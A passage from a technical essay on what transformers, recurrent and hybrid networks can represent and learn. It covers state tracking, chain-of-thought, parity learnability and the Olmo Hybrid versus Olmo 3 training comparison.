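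The theorem rules out a single fixed-depth network for all lengths. It does not rule out a network that can follow the games people actually play. Two neighbouring swaps combine into one rearrangement of the five cups, of which there are only 120. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this idea into a transformer with 4 log n + 5 layers, with log n rounded up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 updates and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000 because it ignores the rounding.)

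They then trained ordinary transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence that the best run handled with at least 95 percent accuracy. In networks 512 units wide, doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, and going from 6 layers to 24 raised the fitted length from about 23 rearrangements to about 310. Width helped far less. Widening a 6-layer network from 128 units to 1,024 raised the fitted length from about 9 rearrangements to about 30. If that trend continued, a 6-layer network would need about 500 trillion units to reach 310. The trend comes from only four widths, but it agrees with the paper's theorem that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in n.

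Depth limits what a model can do on this kind of task in one pass, and a company can raise that limit by building a deeper model. Many models now grow without getting deeper, which hardly improves their performance on these tasks.

### What a recurrent network forgets

A recurrent network can solve the shell game with one layer. It stores the current arrangement, which takes about seven bits, and updates it after every swap. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, one-layer recurrent networks learned the five-object task at every length tested, while transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. Transformers also needed more layers for an easier task inside TC0. Either transformers can express only part of TC0, or weights that solve the task exist but training did not find them.

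Recurrent networks are weak at exact recall. Suppose a network reads m random bits and is only then told which one to report. To be able to report any of them correctly, its memory must end in a different state for each of the 2^m possible lists, which requires at least m bits. A memory of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits, so it cannot store an arbitrary list of 16,001. Longer training or better data can't remove this limit. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier position, so it can look up the bit it needs.

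This limit follows from a counting argument, so unlike the limit on transformers, it does not depend on an unproved conjecture. It is also easier to avoid, since engineers can enlarge the memory. But if the memory grows with the text, a recurrent network loses its main advantage, which is that reading each new word takes the same amount of computation.

### Sequential power and parallel training

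A classical recurrent network can't begin its thousandth update until it has finished the previous 999. In training, the whole text is available to a transformer in advance, so it can process all the positions in a layer at once. This parallelism is a large part of why companies can train transformers on trillions of tokens. It also keeps a transformer in TC0, because a computation that finishes in a fixed number of parallel stages can't carry out a long chain of dependent steps.

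If a network could solve every problem in P in a single pass, that pass would be slow on long inputs however much parallel hardware it ran on, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which few theorists believe. *Olmo Hybrid* calls this conflict the expressivity-parallelism tradeoff and argues that transformers do not strike the best balance, because some other designs can compute more in one pass and are nearly as easy to run in parallel.

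The main candidates are linear recurrent networks, which update their memory h with a matrix:

h_i = A_i · h_(i−1) + B_i · x_i

Here x_i is the new input, and A_i and B_i are matrices. A product of matrices can be computed in pairs, like the swaps, so 1,024 updates again take about ten rounds instead of 1,024. Whether such a network can track state depends on the matrices A_i. Of two well-known designs, S4 uses the same matrix at every step, and Mamba uses matrices that only rescale each number in the memory separately. Neither can record the order of updates as the shell game requires, and Merrill and colleagues proved that both designs stay within TC0.

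A small change to the matrix can fix this. *Olmo Hybrid* uses a design called Gated DeltaNet, in which A is roughly I − c·kkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the input, and c is an adjustable factor. Suppose the memory holds two numbers and k is (1, −1)/√2. With c = 1, the update replaces both numbers with their average, which erases the difference between them. With c = 2, it swaps them, which is a move in the shell game. The original Gated DeltaNet kept c below 1. Letting c range up to 2 adds almost no computation and makes hard state tracking possible.

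### Tracking, recall and both at once

*Olmo Hybrid* proves that a network with both attention and recurrent layers can do a task that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can do. In the task, a program stores a long list of bits and five variables that each point to a place in the list. It swaps the variables many times, then looks up the bit that one of them points to. A transformer can't follow the swaps (assuming TC0 ≠ NC1), and a recurrent network can't store the list. A hybrid can follow the swaps with its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. It can also look up all five bits first and then shuffle them.

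A second theorem shows that a hybrid can solve every problem in the class NC1 if the input ends with enough blank tokens for the network to use as workspace. One such problem is deciding whether a formula of ANDs and ORs is true. Neither a transformer nor a recurrent network alone can do this for formulas of every length, even with the blank tokens.

*Olmo Hybrid* also tested these predictions on small four-layer networks trained on short computer programs. The table gives the percent accuracy of each network's best run. Random guessing would score about 20 on state tracking, which has five possible answers, and 50 on the other tasks.

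| Task | Transformer | Linear recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 8 updates | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking, 128 updates | 23 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall from 64 bits | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recall from 128 bits | 96 | 68 | 100 |
| Both, 32 swaps and 32 bits | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Both, 128 swaps and 128 bits | 54 | 64 | 100 |

When *Olmo Hybrid* kept the factor c at its original lower range, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 36 percent on 128 updates and to 57 percent on the largest combined task. Recall was unaffected. Since little else had changed, this is good evidence that accuracy on these tasks depended on the ability to swap.

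The results fit the pattern the theorems predict, but the networks failed on easier tasks than those the theorems rule out. The recurrent network's memory held thousands of numbers, many times what it needed to store 128 bits. The transformer scored only 51 percent on four updates, though four layers can probably represent that task, since Merrill and Sabharwal's 6-layer networks managed about 23 updates. So each failure must be partly due to training rather than expressivity.

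### How written steps add depth

Instead of answering in one pass, a language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back as input. In the shell game, it can write the ball's position after each swap: 3, 5, 5. For each new token, the model only has to look at the last position and the next swap and make one small update, which a few layers can handle however long the game is. The written token goes back in at the bottom of the network, so the result passes through all the layers again.

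Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps, one for each gate. The network stores a description of the circuit in the numbers that mark each position, so at each step it can look up the next gate, retrieve that gate's inputs by attention, and write the output. This works even with a fixed number of bits of precision. However, the circuit, and therefore the network, may differ for each input length.

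Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) avoided this drawback in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to find that position, then looks for the most recent token that records a symbol written there. Each written step therefore simulates one step of the machine, and the same weights work for every input length.

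What a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the length n of the input:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 | Adding up a list |
| About log n | Still at most TC0 | No added example |
| About n | Any tracking of a finite number of states | The shell game |
| About n² | Some searches through a network | Whether one-way streets connect two places |
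| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P | Working out the output of any given circuit |

A logarithmic number of written steps adds nothing, because short chains have few possible contents. If each step is a 0 or a 1, ten steps can contain only 1,024 different sequences. A circuit can try all of these in parallel, check which one the transformer would have written, and use its answer. With n steps there are 2ⁿ sequences, and trying them all would take too many gates.

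Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Even shallow networks solved the task with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, no better than guessing. Some of this gain could have come from having more to learn from, since every intermediate result is another correct answer to imitate. To test this, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. Those networks did only a little better than ones trained on just the final answer, so most of the gain came from feeding the steps back in.

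### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Written steps are slow because the model has to produce them one after another. A faster option is to add blank tokens, called padding, to the input. The network can process them all at once, and each provides another place to store intermediate results. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many padding tokens can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. Padding therefore adds workspace but no sequential depth, and the network still cannot solve the shell game. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that this result hardly depends on the type of attention or the width. It does depend on precision, because with a fixed number of bits, padded transformers solve only the problems in AC0.

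A transformer can also run the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. Repeating a block about log n times is enough for the shell game, whereas log n written steps are not. With padding, which *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes as expanding the workspace, the same number of repetitions is enough to tell whether a path connects two points in a network. In each round, the transformer marks two points as connected if both connect to a third point, so the longest path it can detect doubles.

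The workspace can be enormous, however. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for this problem needs n³ padding tokens for n points. A 32-layer transformer is deep enough for 128 points but would need about 2.1 million padding tokens. Their 80-layer transformer is deep enough for 2.1 billion points but would need about 10²⁸. Input-size limits based on depth alone are therefore much too high for this task.

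Another advantage of repeated layers over written steps is that they pass on more information. A repeated block passes its full list of internal numbers to the next round, while a chain of thought sends only the written token from the top layer back to the bottom, and that token carries only about 16 bits. This is plenty for the position of a ball, but if each update changes 1,000 bits, the model has to write at least 63 tokens per update. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work showed that repeated layers can do everything a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. However, each round of a repeated block processes the whole input, while a written step processes one new token.

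### Whether long reasoning could be enough

The online argument that the three conditions come from included the claim that, given the right weights, long written reasoning can probably represent enough to get general intelligence started. A transformer that writes polynomially many steps can solve any problem in P. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with no limit on the number of steps, it can imitate any Turing machine. These theorems answer the common objection that a fixed number of layers keeps a language model from following long chains of reasoning. If thinking is a computation that takes a feasible number of steps, some transformer can carry it out.

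A rough comparison with the brain suggests that a network need not take an enormous number of steps. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times per second, so at 200 steps per second an hour of thought takes about 720,000 sequential steps. A 126-layer network runs 1.26 million layers in sequence to write 10,000 tokens. These figures compare only the number of sequential steps. The brain also does a vast amount in parallel at each step, while the network has to compress its results into a 16-bit token after every 126 layers.

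But being able to imitate any Turing machine is a weak qualification for general intelligence. Universal Turing machines can run any program written on their tape, and the simplest have only a few internal states. A small transformer can imitate one of these, so it could run a program for general intelligence if someone put that program in its input. The theorems therefore remove a reason to think that long reasoning must fail, but they give no reason to think that a model with 100 billion weights would contain the program, let alone that training would find it. The claim is easier to defend because it concerns only a start, after which the model could help improve its own training.

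The proofs also depend on the transformer being able to read back everything it has written. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real limit on context, while a month of uninterrupted reasoning at 50 tokens per second would produce about 130 million. A model can save notes in files and reopen them later, which restores something like the unlimited tape, but it then has to select what to save. The amount of computation is another obstacle. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps means generating 100 million tokens, each of which takes a full pass through the network, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect polynomially many passes to be impractical with a large model. An ordinary program that the model writes and runs could do much of this work, but the ability would then belong to the model and its tools together.

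Precision is a smaller problem, since the theorem of Li and colleagues holds with a fixed number of bits. Sharp attention is harder to maintain over long texts. Many of the proofs assume that a position can put all its attention on the best match, but softmax gives every position some share. A position whose score is 10 higher than those of a thousand others gets 96 percent of the attention, but with a million others it gets only about 2 percent. A lead of 20 would raise that to 99.8 percent, so the scores need to grow only slowly with the length of the text. However, query-key normalization limits how far they can grow.

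Finally, the proofs assume that every step is correct. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and no mistakes are corrected, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time and a chain of 10,000 almost never does. If the model does every step three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error at each step falls to about 3 in a million, and a chain of 10,000 steps succeeds 97 percent of the time. This works only if the three attempts fail independently, and a model that misunderstands a step will probably get it wrong the same way each time. Long chains of reasoning therefore depend on the model's ability to notice its own mistakes, which none of these theorems covers.

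## Why training can miss a solution the network could represent

Theorists usually prove that a transformer can carry out a computation by constructing the weights by hand. This establishes expressivity, meaning that suitable weights exist. But training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, and it may never reach anything similar. Learnability depends on whether gradient descent can reach suitable weights with a feasible amount of data and computation, and whether the weights it reaches also work on inputs outside the training data.

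### A rule hidden among 50 bits

Parity is a good example for separating whether a network can represent a solution from whether training can find it, because weights that solve it are easy to write down. Each input is a string of 50 random bits, and three positions, such as 4, 17 and 32, are chosen in advance but not given to the network. The correct output is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn this rule from strings paired with their correct outputs.

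A small network can represent any such rule. It gives the chosen positions a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, so the weighted sum is the number of chosen bits that are 1. A few rectified linear units then convert the possible sums 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 0 and 1. According to *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017), a single hidden layer with only a few units per bit is enough for every possible subset.

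A small number of examples is also enough to identify the right subset. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions out of 50, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples almost always leave only the right subset. For 10 positions out of 50, there are about 10 billion subsets, but 40 examples are enough. Gaussian elimination, an ordinary algebraic method, can find the subset quickly from slightly more than 50 examples. So if training fails, the cause must be the search for the weights.

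### Why the gradient reveals so little

The argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues starts from the formula for the gradient. Write the correct output h as +1 or −1, let p be the network's output, and take half the average squared difference between them as the loss. The gradient for a weight w is then

gradient = average of (p · ∂p/∂w) − average of (h · ∂p/∂w)

Only the second average depends on which subset is right, because the first does not include the correct answers. The second measures how well the network's response to a change in w correlates with the correct answers.

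Two different parities always agree on exactly half of all strings. For example, the parity of positions 4, 17 and 32 matches the parity of positions 4, 17 and 33 only when bits 32 and 33 are equal. A learner that has found two of the three positions therefore still scores 50 percent, the same as one that has found none.

The response ∂p/∂w is a single function of the input, so it cannot correlate strongly with many unrelated functions at once. If G² is the average square of the response, the squares of its correlations with all the candidate parities add up to at most G², just as the squared components of an arrow along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length. With M candidate subsets, the typical correlation is therefore at most G/√M, which is G/140 for subsets of 3 positions out of 50 and about G/100,000 for subsets of 10.

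Training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a random error of about G/√B. By this rough measure, the signal stays below the noise until the batch has about as many examples as there are candidate subsets.

This bound holds for every architecture, so making the network wider or deeper does not remove the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested it with a hidden layer of 10 units per bit and a subset of the bits chosen uniformly at random. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

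The argument is strong evidence about ordinary training, but it does not prove that gradients can never reveal a parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, add that the formal impossibility theorems assume the gradient contains small errors that an adversary may choose. They also note that specially designed networks can learn parities in polynomial time by stochastic gradient descent, but nobody uses such networks for language models.

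### Progress that the loss curve hides

Ordinary training does succeed when there are only a few hidden positions. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022) trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, every design succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs, although a few, including the transformer, needed larger batches.

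In most of these runs the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. Barak and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that training searches blindly until it happens on a solution. Blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Making the network much wider eventually stopped helping, whereas blind search would have kept getting faster with more units searching in parallel.

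Instead, each step pushes the weights on the hidden positions slightly differently from the rest. The difference is too small to affect accuracy at first, but it accumulates until the network suddenly starts answering correctly. Barak and colleagues detected this accumulation while accuracy was still flat by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that training has stalled. But training long enough to find the solution can be impractical. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of candidate subsets, finding 10 hidden positions out of 50 takes about 500,000 times as many steps as finding 3.

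### Answers that change with every bit

Transformers struggle with parity even when it is computed over the whole string, so that there is no subset to find. Recurrent networks learn this task easily and continue to get it right on longer strings. The gradient argument cannot explain the difference, since it applies to every architecture and depends on there being a hidden subset.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this failure with a measure called average sensitivity. A string's sensitivity is the number of its bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, and average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. For strings of 100 bits, average sensitivity is 100 for parity, about 8 for deciding whether most bits are 1, and 1 for copying the first bit.

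To compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, a transformer must change its answer whenever one bit flips. Its attention takes weighted averages over positions, so if the attention weights are about equal, flipping one bit out of n shifts the average by only about 1/n, and the network has to amplify that shift into the opposite answer. It can do so with large parameters or with layer normalization, which divides by the spread of the values and so greatly magnifies differences when the spread is tiny. But the same amplification magnifies the effect of small changes in the parameters. Hahn and Rofin proved that, on long enough strings, even a tiny random change to the parameters of a transformer that computes parity will substantially alter its answers. Such solutions lie in narrow, steep minima of the loss, which gradient descent can easily miss.

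They tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and then slightly changing the weights. The damage grew with string length for parity, but for three less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew. In runs on 25-bit strings, the steepness rose sharply when the loss fell to zero, as one would expect if training had reached a narrow minimum.

The theorem applies only to very long inputs and to transformers in which every position can attend to every other, unlike those in most language models. It also describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes through it. Still, direct tests show the same difficulty. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether a series of 16 to 64 rearrangements amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which is a parity problem. With only the final answer as a training target,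 the models' accuracy stayed between 46 and 51 percent even after 120,000 steps.

### The globality barrier

Parity is hard to learn because no small part of the input gives any hint of the answer. Parity is an artificial task, but more natural tasks share this property. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measures it with the globality degree, the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must examine together to do noticeably better than guessing, if the learner already knows how often each token occurs. For the parity of k hidden bits, with k at most half the length of the string, the globality degree is k, because examining only k − 1 of those bits reveals nothing about the answer.

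In the main example, the input lists the links between 2n points, which form either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each. The network must determine whether two marked points are in the same ring. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n.

A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn this task for n = 7 and above, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples per step. For models with 25 and 85 million parameters, the amount of training needed also rose steeply as n grew. A lack of depth is probably not the reason, because following seven links takes only three rounds of the method that doubles the reachable distance each time.

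On an easier version with random links between 24 points, a transformer passed 80 percent accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Well-connected points are more likely to have a path between them, and Abbe and colleagues found evidence that the transformer was relying on how many links each point had instead of following paths. The rings remove this clue because every point has the same number of links.

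They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing exactly when the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved only that efficient learning fails when the degree grows, and only for a variant of the task with either one ring or three. The proof assumes random initial weights, limited training precision, and a network that initially treats all input positions alike. A design that happens to direct attention to the right tokens could therefore get around the barrier.

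### Breaking the task into steps

Supplying intermediate answers during training removes most of the difficulty. For the parity of hidden bits x₁ to x_k, each written as +1 or −1, the steps are the running results

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = y₁ · x₂, …, y_k = y_(k−1) · x_k

Each result depends on only two earlier tokens, so the globality degree falls to 2. With 10 hidden positions out of 50, training has to find the right pair among fewer than 2,000 at each of nine steps, instead of the right subset among 10 billion. The network can also learn all the steps at once, because the training text contains the correct earlier results. Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient update under these conditions.

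Writing out intermediate steps also removes the excessive sensitivity. Each running result depends only on the previous result and one new bit, however long the string is. With written steps, Hahn and Rofin found little steepness in the loss even at about 300 bits.

Supervising intermediate steps can also help networks other than transformers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a convolutional network several small pictures, each containing a sloping line, and trained it to tell whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. With three pictures, training on the final answer alone failed completely, even after 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the direction of each line during training, 2,500 steps were enough to find a good solution. Judging one slope and computing the parity of three known bits are both easy, but the final answer gave almost no information about how to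 judge a slope.

A network can sometimes learn a task from intermediate targets without receiving its earlier answers as input. *Ceiling of a Task* also trained four-layer transformers to predict the running parity at every position without feeding those predictions back in, and they learned the task in 15 of 18 runs. Li and colleagues had found similar targets of little use for rearrangements of five objects. The difference fits the theory, because one pass through a network of fixed depth can compute parity but probably not the result of a long series of rearrangements, and intermediate targets can only help training find a solution that the network can represent.

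In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give perhaps the clearest evidence that training on answers alone can miss a solution the network could represent. Their method first trains a transformer to write out the steps of a parity computation, then removes the steps from the training text one at a time. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer trained this way ends up computing the parity directly, with no written steps, although learning to do this from the answers alone is computationally hard. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removes the steps in growing batches, so that 1,024 hidden bits require 10 stages instead of about a thousand.

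### When nobody supplies the steps

Abbe and colleagues extended their theorem to transformers that can write intermediate tokens but get no guidance on what to write. These transformers also fail on the ring task, because the training signal still depends only on the final answer, and none of the first useful steps would improve that answer.

Ordinary text contains some worked solutions, mixed with many bare answers. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) imitated this mix by training a model to compute the parity of 50-bit strings. A quarter of the training examples listed every intermediate result, and the rest gave only the final parity. After about 10 million examples, the model still did no better than guessing when it always chose its most probable next token.

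The model had learned to compute parity from the worked examples, but the mixture led it to stop too soon. Out of 100 examples, 25 begin with the first running result, which is the first bit, and then continue. Of the 75 bare answers, about 37 equal the first bit and end there. After writing that symbol, the model therefore correctly predicts that stopping is more likely than continuing. Continuing becomes more likely only when worked examples make up more than a third of the data, and the experiments found a threshold near there. A short phase of reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised accuracy to 100 percent.

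Even if the training data contain no worked solutions, a reward for the final answer can lead a model to discover the steps, provided that some of the problems are easy. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model starts at one point of a chain and must name the chain's end. When the start is one link from the end, a model that tries moves at random will often succeed, and the reward teaches it to follow a link. It can then solve longer chains by repeating that step. The paper proves that training a simplified one-layer transformer finds this method in polynomial time if enough of the problems start near the end. If almost none do, the model's behavior hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

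A model that seems unable to learn an ability may need easier problems or more worked solutions in its training data. Making the model larger does not by itself add either.

### Tables in place of rules

Training can also lower the loss without producing a general rule. The loss is computed only on the training data, so a network that cannot represent the rule can still reduce its loss by storing the answers to common cases.

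In the shell game with five cups, each swap involves one of ten pairs, so there are 100 possible games with two swaps, 100,000 with five and 10 billion with ten. If most training games are short, a transformer too shallow for long games can memorize the short ones as a table and do well on average, but it will guess on long games. A larger network with more data can hold a larger table, but each additional swap multiplies the number of entries by ten, so the larger network can handle only slightly longer games.

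Training can also produce a lookup table when a general rule exists. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) describes a transformer that computes parity by finding the proportion of 1s and looking up a stored answer for that proportion. This works perfectly for strings of 30 bits. But the stored answer for a proportion of one half would be wrong for strings of 40 bits, because half of 30 is 15, which is odd, while half of 40 is 20, which is even.

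Researchers check for such solutions by training a model on short problems and testing it on longer ones, which they call length generalization. Abbe and colleagues taught a transformer to solve the ring task by writing out its path from one marked point. The training paths had 6 steps and the test paths had 12, but all the graphs had 24 points, so the test inputs were no longer than the training inputs. The model quickly became perfect on 6 steps but failed on 12, having learned the length of the solution along with the steps.

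Letting the model see only the question and its latest result at each step fixed this, because the seventh step then looked just like the first. The model then handled the longer paths. The restriction removed information that the model had been using, but none of it was useful for the general rule. With the same idea, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits generalized to 50 or 55 bits. Models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits managed 18 digits, and with an unusual input format, models trained on 4 digits managed 26. These are large improvements, although a model that had learned addition exactly would not be limited to 18 digits.

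Removing the written steps tends to bring the problem back. As the transformers of Tsilivis and colleagues learned to replace more of the written steps with a single pass, they did worse on inputs from a different distribution. With the number of parameters fixed, wide networks learned to do this more reliably than deep ones, which suggests that the networks were finding parallel shortcuts rather than running the original steps one layer at a time.

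### The bias toward simple functions

Transformers' bias toward insensitive functions makes parity hard for them but helps with most other tasks. Changing one word of a film review rarely reverses its verdict, so a model biased toward answers that depend only weakly on each word will usually generalize well.

This preference matters because the training data alone never determine which function a network learns. There are 1,024 strings of 10 bits, and if a network trains on 128 of them, 2⁸⁹⁶ different functions fit the training labels perfectly. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on samples like this, labeled by random functions. The transformers' answers on strings outside the sample were less sensitive than the original functions. New transformers that learned these smoother functions in full also ended up in flatter regions of the loss. A network that favored arbitrary functions would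 do better on random labels only by luck, and far worse on anything with a pattern.

Several results from 2026 turn this advantage into guarantees, each under strong assumptions. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, start from tasks that a small transformer can solve by counting and comparing, such as checking whether parentheses balance. A larger transformer can contain the small one as a part, as long as the weights that would interfere with it are zero. This fixes relatively few of the weights and leaves the rest free, so a surprisingly large share of all weight settings solve the task. For a network with L layers of width d, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to

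L · d · log Q / ε

Here Q is the number of values a weight can take and ε is the acceptable error rate. Counting all the weights would give d² instead of d.

However, the learner in this theorem draws random weights until they fit all the examples, which would take far too long for a real network. The theorem also covers only networks with one attention head per layer, and the paper reports no experiments. Such a learner would need few examples for hidden parities too, so the theorem addresses whether a solution that fits the examples will generalize, but leaves open whether gradient descent will find one.

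Lintilhac and Shaikh derive a similar guarantee for functions that combine a few parities of a few bits each. They assume that the trained network's weights are at least as small as those of a solution they construct by hand, and that the loss around them is at least as flat. The networks they trained met this assumption easily. For a sum of ten two-bit parities on strings of 20 bits, their bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples, but only when they measure one of its terms by experiment. When they derive every term mathematically, the bound needs about 2 billion examples, but only about a million such strings exist.

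*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent finds the solution when the target function averages the inputs at certain fixed positions and then applies a simple layer, as in one layer of a convolutional network. The excess loss falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training steps. The proof assumes one layer, attention based on position alone, normally distributed inputs and unlimited data. Unlike in parity, each relevant input in these tasks affects the answer by itself, so the gradient points toward it from the start.

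Many practical tasks contain both kinds of problem. In long multiplication, the last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. A network gets a clear signal for both and learns them early. A middle digit depends on many digits and carries at once, and knowing only some of these helps little. Tsilivis and colleagues note that transformers seem unable to learn multiplication from the answers alone, but can do it in one pass after training on written steps that are gradually removed.

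## Whether a more expressive architecture gains more from the same data

If training often misses solutions that a network could represent, a more expressive network might learn no more than a less expressive one. *Olmo Hybrid* argues that more expressive architectures should nevertheless learn more. Its expressivity thesis holds that an architecture should be able to represent as many natural problems as possible, as long as it stays trainable and can process huge amounts of text in parallel. Classical machine learning is more cautious about expressivity, because a model that can represent almost anything may fit the noise in its data. The thesis relies on neural networks' bias toward simple functions to prevent that. But this bias doesn't help training find a solution like a hidden parity, so the thesis needs evidence from real training runs.

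### Two models with 7 billion parameters

The best evidence comes from two language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained on up to 6 trillion tokens each. One, Olmo 3 7B, is a transformer. The other is a hybrid in which 75 percent of the layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, a recurrent type that helps with state tracking. These replaced attention layers that covered only the latest 4,096 tokens. The remaining layers are ordinary attention layers, which help with exact recall.

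The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer, and its performance on six other benchmarks with 19 to 58 percent fewer. Ai2's model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, describes the hybrid as roughly twice as data-efficient. That is right for MMLU, but the loss on web text implies a factor of about 1.5. The two models trained at about the same speed per token, so the hybrid's use of fewer tokens also reduced computing time.

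The benchmark scores were more mixed. The table shows them after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data.

| Subject | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
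| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid's low code score after pretraining is some evidence against the paper's argument, because following the variables in a program is its main example of a task that favors hybrids. The score doesn't refute the argument, though, since code benchmarks mostly test writing short programs, which may require little long-range tracking. The hybrid caught up during mid-training, but the team had also doubled the batch size for that stage and slightly changed the data, so the architecture may not be the cause.

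On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3, a transformer, scored 70.9. Part of this gap comes from the different methods used to extend the two models to long texts. With the same method for both, the scores were 76.9 and 70.9, and Olmo 3 was ahead at 4,000 tokens.

The hybrid did worse in some later stages. After fine-tuning on long written reasoning, it scored 80.5 on MMLU to the transformer's 74.9, but 55.2 to 57.6 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. After two more stages, which trained the models to answer without long reasoning, it scored 10.2 on AIME to the transformer's 20.4. This may be partly because the team reused training examples developed for the transformer and had numerical trouble, apparently from rounding errors that built up as the recurrent layers updated their memory. Another possible reason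 is that a transformer can already track state by writing out its steps, so the hybrid's extra expressivity may matter less when a model reasons in writing.

The pretraining runs also differed in more than architecture. The hybrid had 7.0 billion parameters to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion, a different learning-rate schedule, and an improved data mix from a larger Olmo model. The team saw similar trends early in training in preliminary runs on the original data mix, so the new mix probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison includes only one large run of each model.

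### What the controlled runs measured

*Olmo Hybrid* also reports smaller runs without these differences. The team trained each architecture at seven sizes, from about 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and optimizer settings. They measured each model's loss at five points, from 10 to 160 training tokens per parameter, and fitted the usual formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to each architecture's 35 measurements.

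With all five constants free, the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. The data exponent β, for example, was 0.213 for the transformer and 0.219 for the hybrid. The team then fixed both exponents at 0.22 to compare the other constants more precisely. The data coefficient B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, with non-overlapping 95 percent confidence intervals of 88.7 to 102.0 and 80.2 to 87.1.

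A 12 percent reduction in B saves more than 12 percent of the data, although the paper equates the two at one point. By the paper's own formula, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same B/D^0.22.

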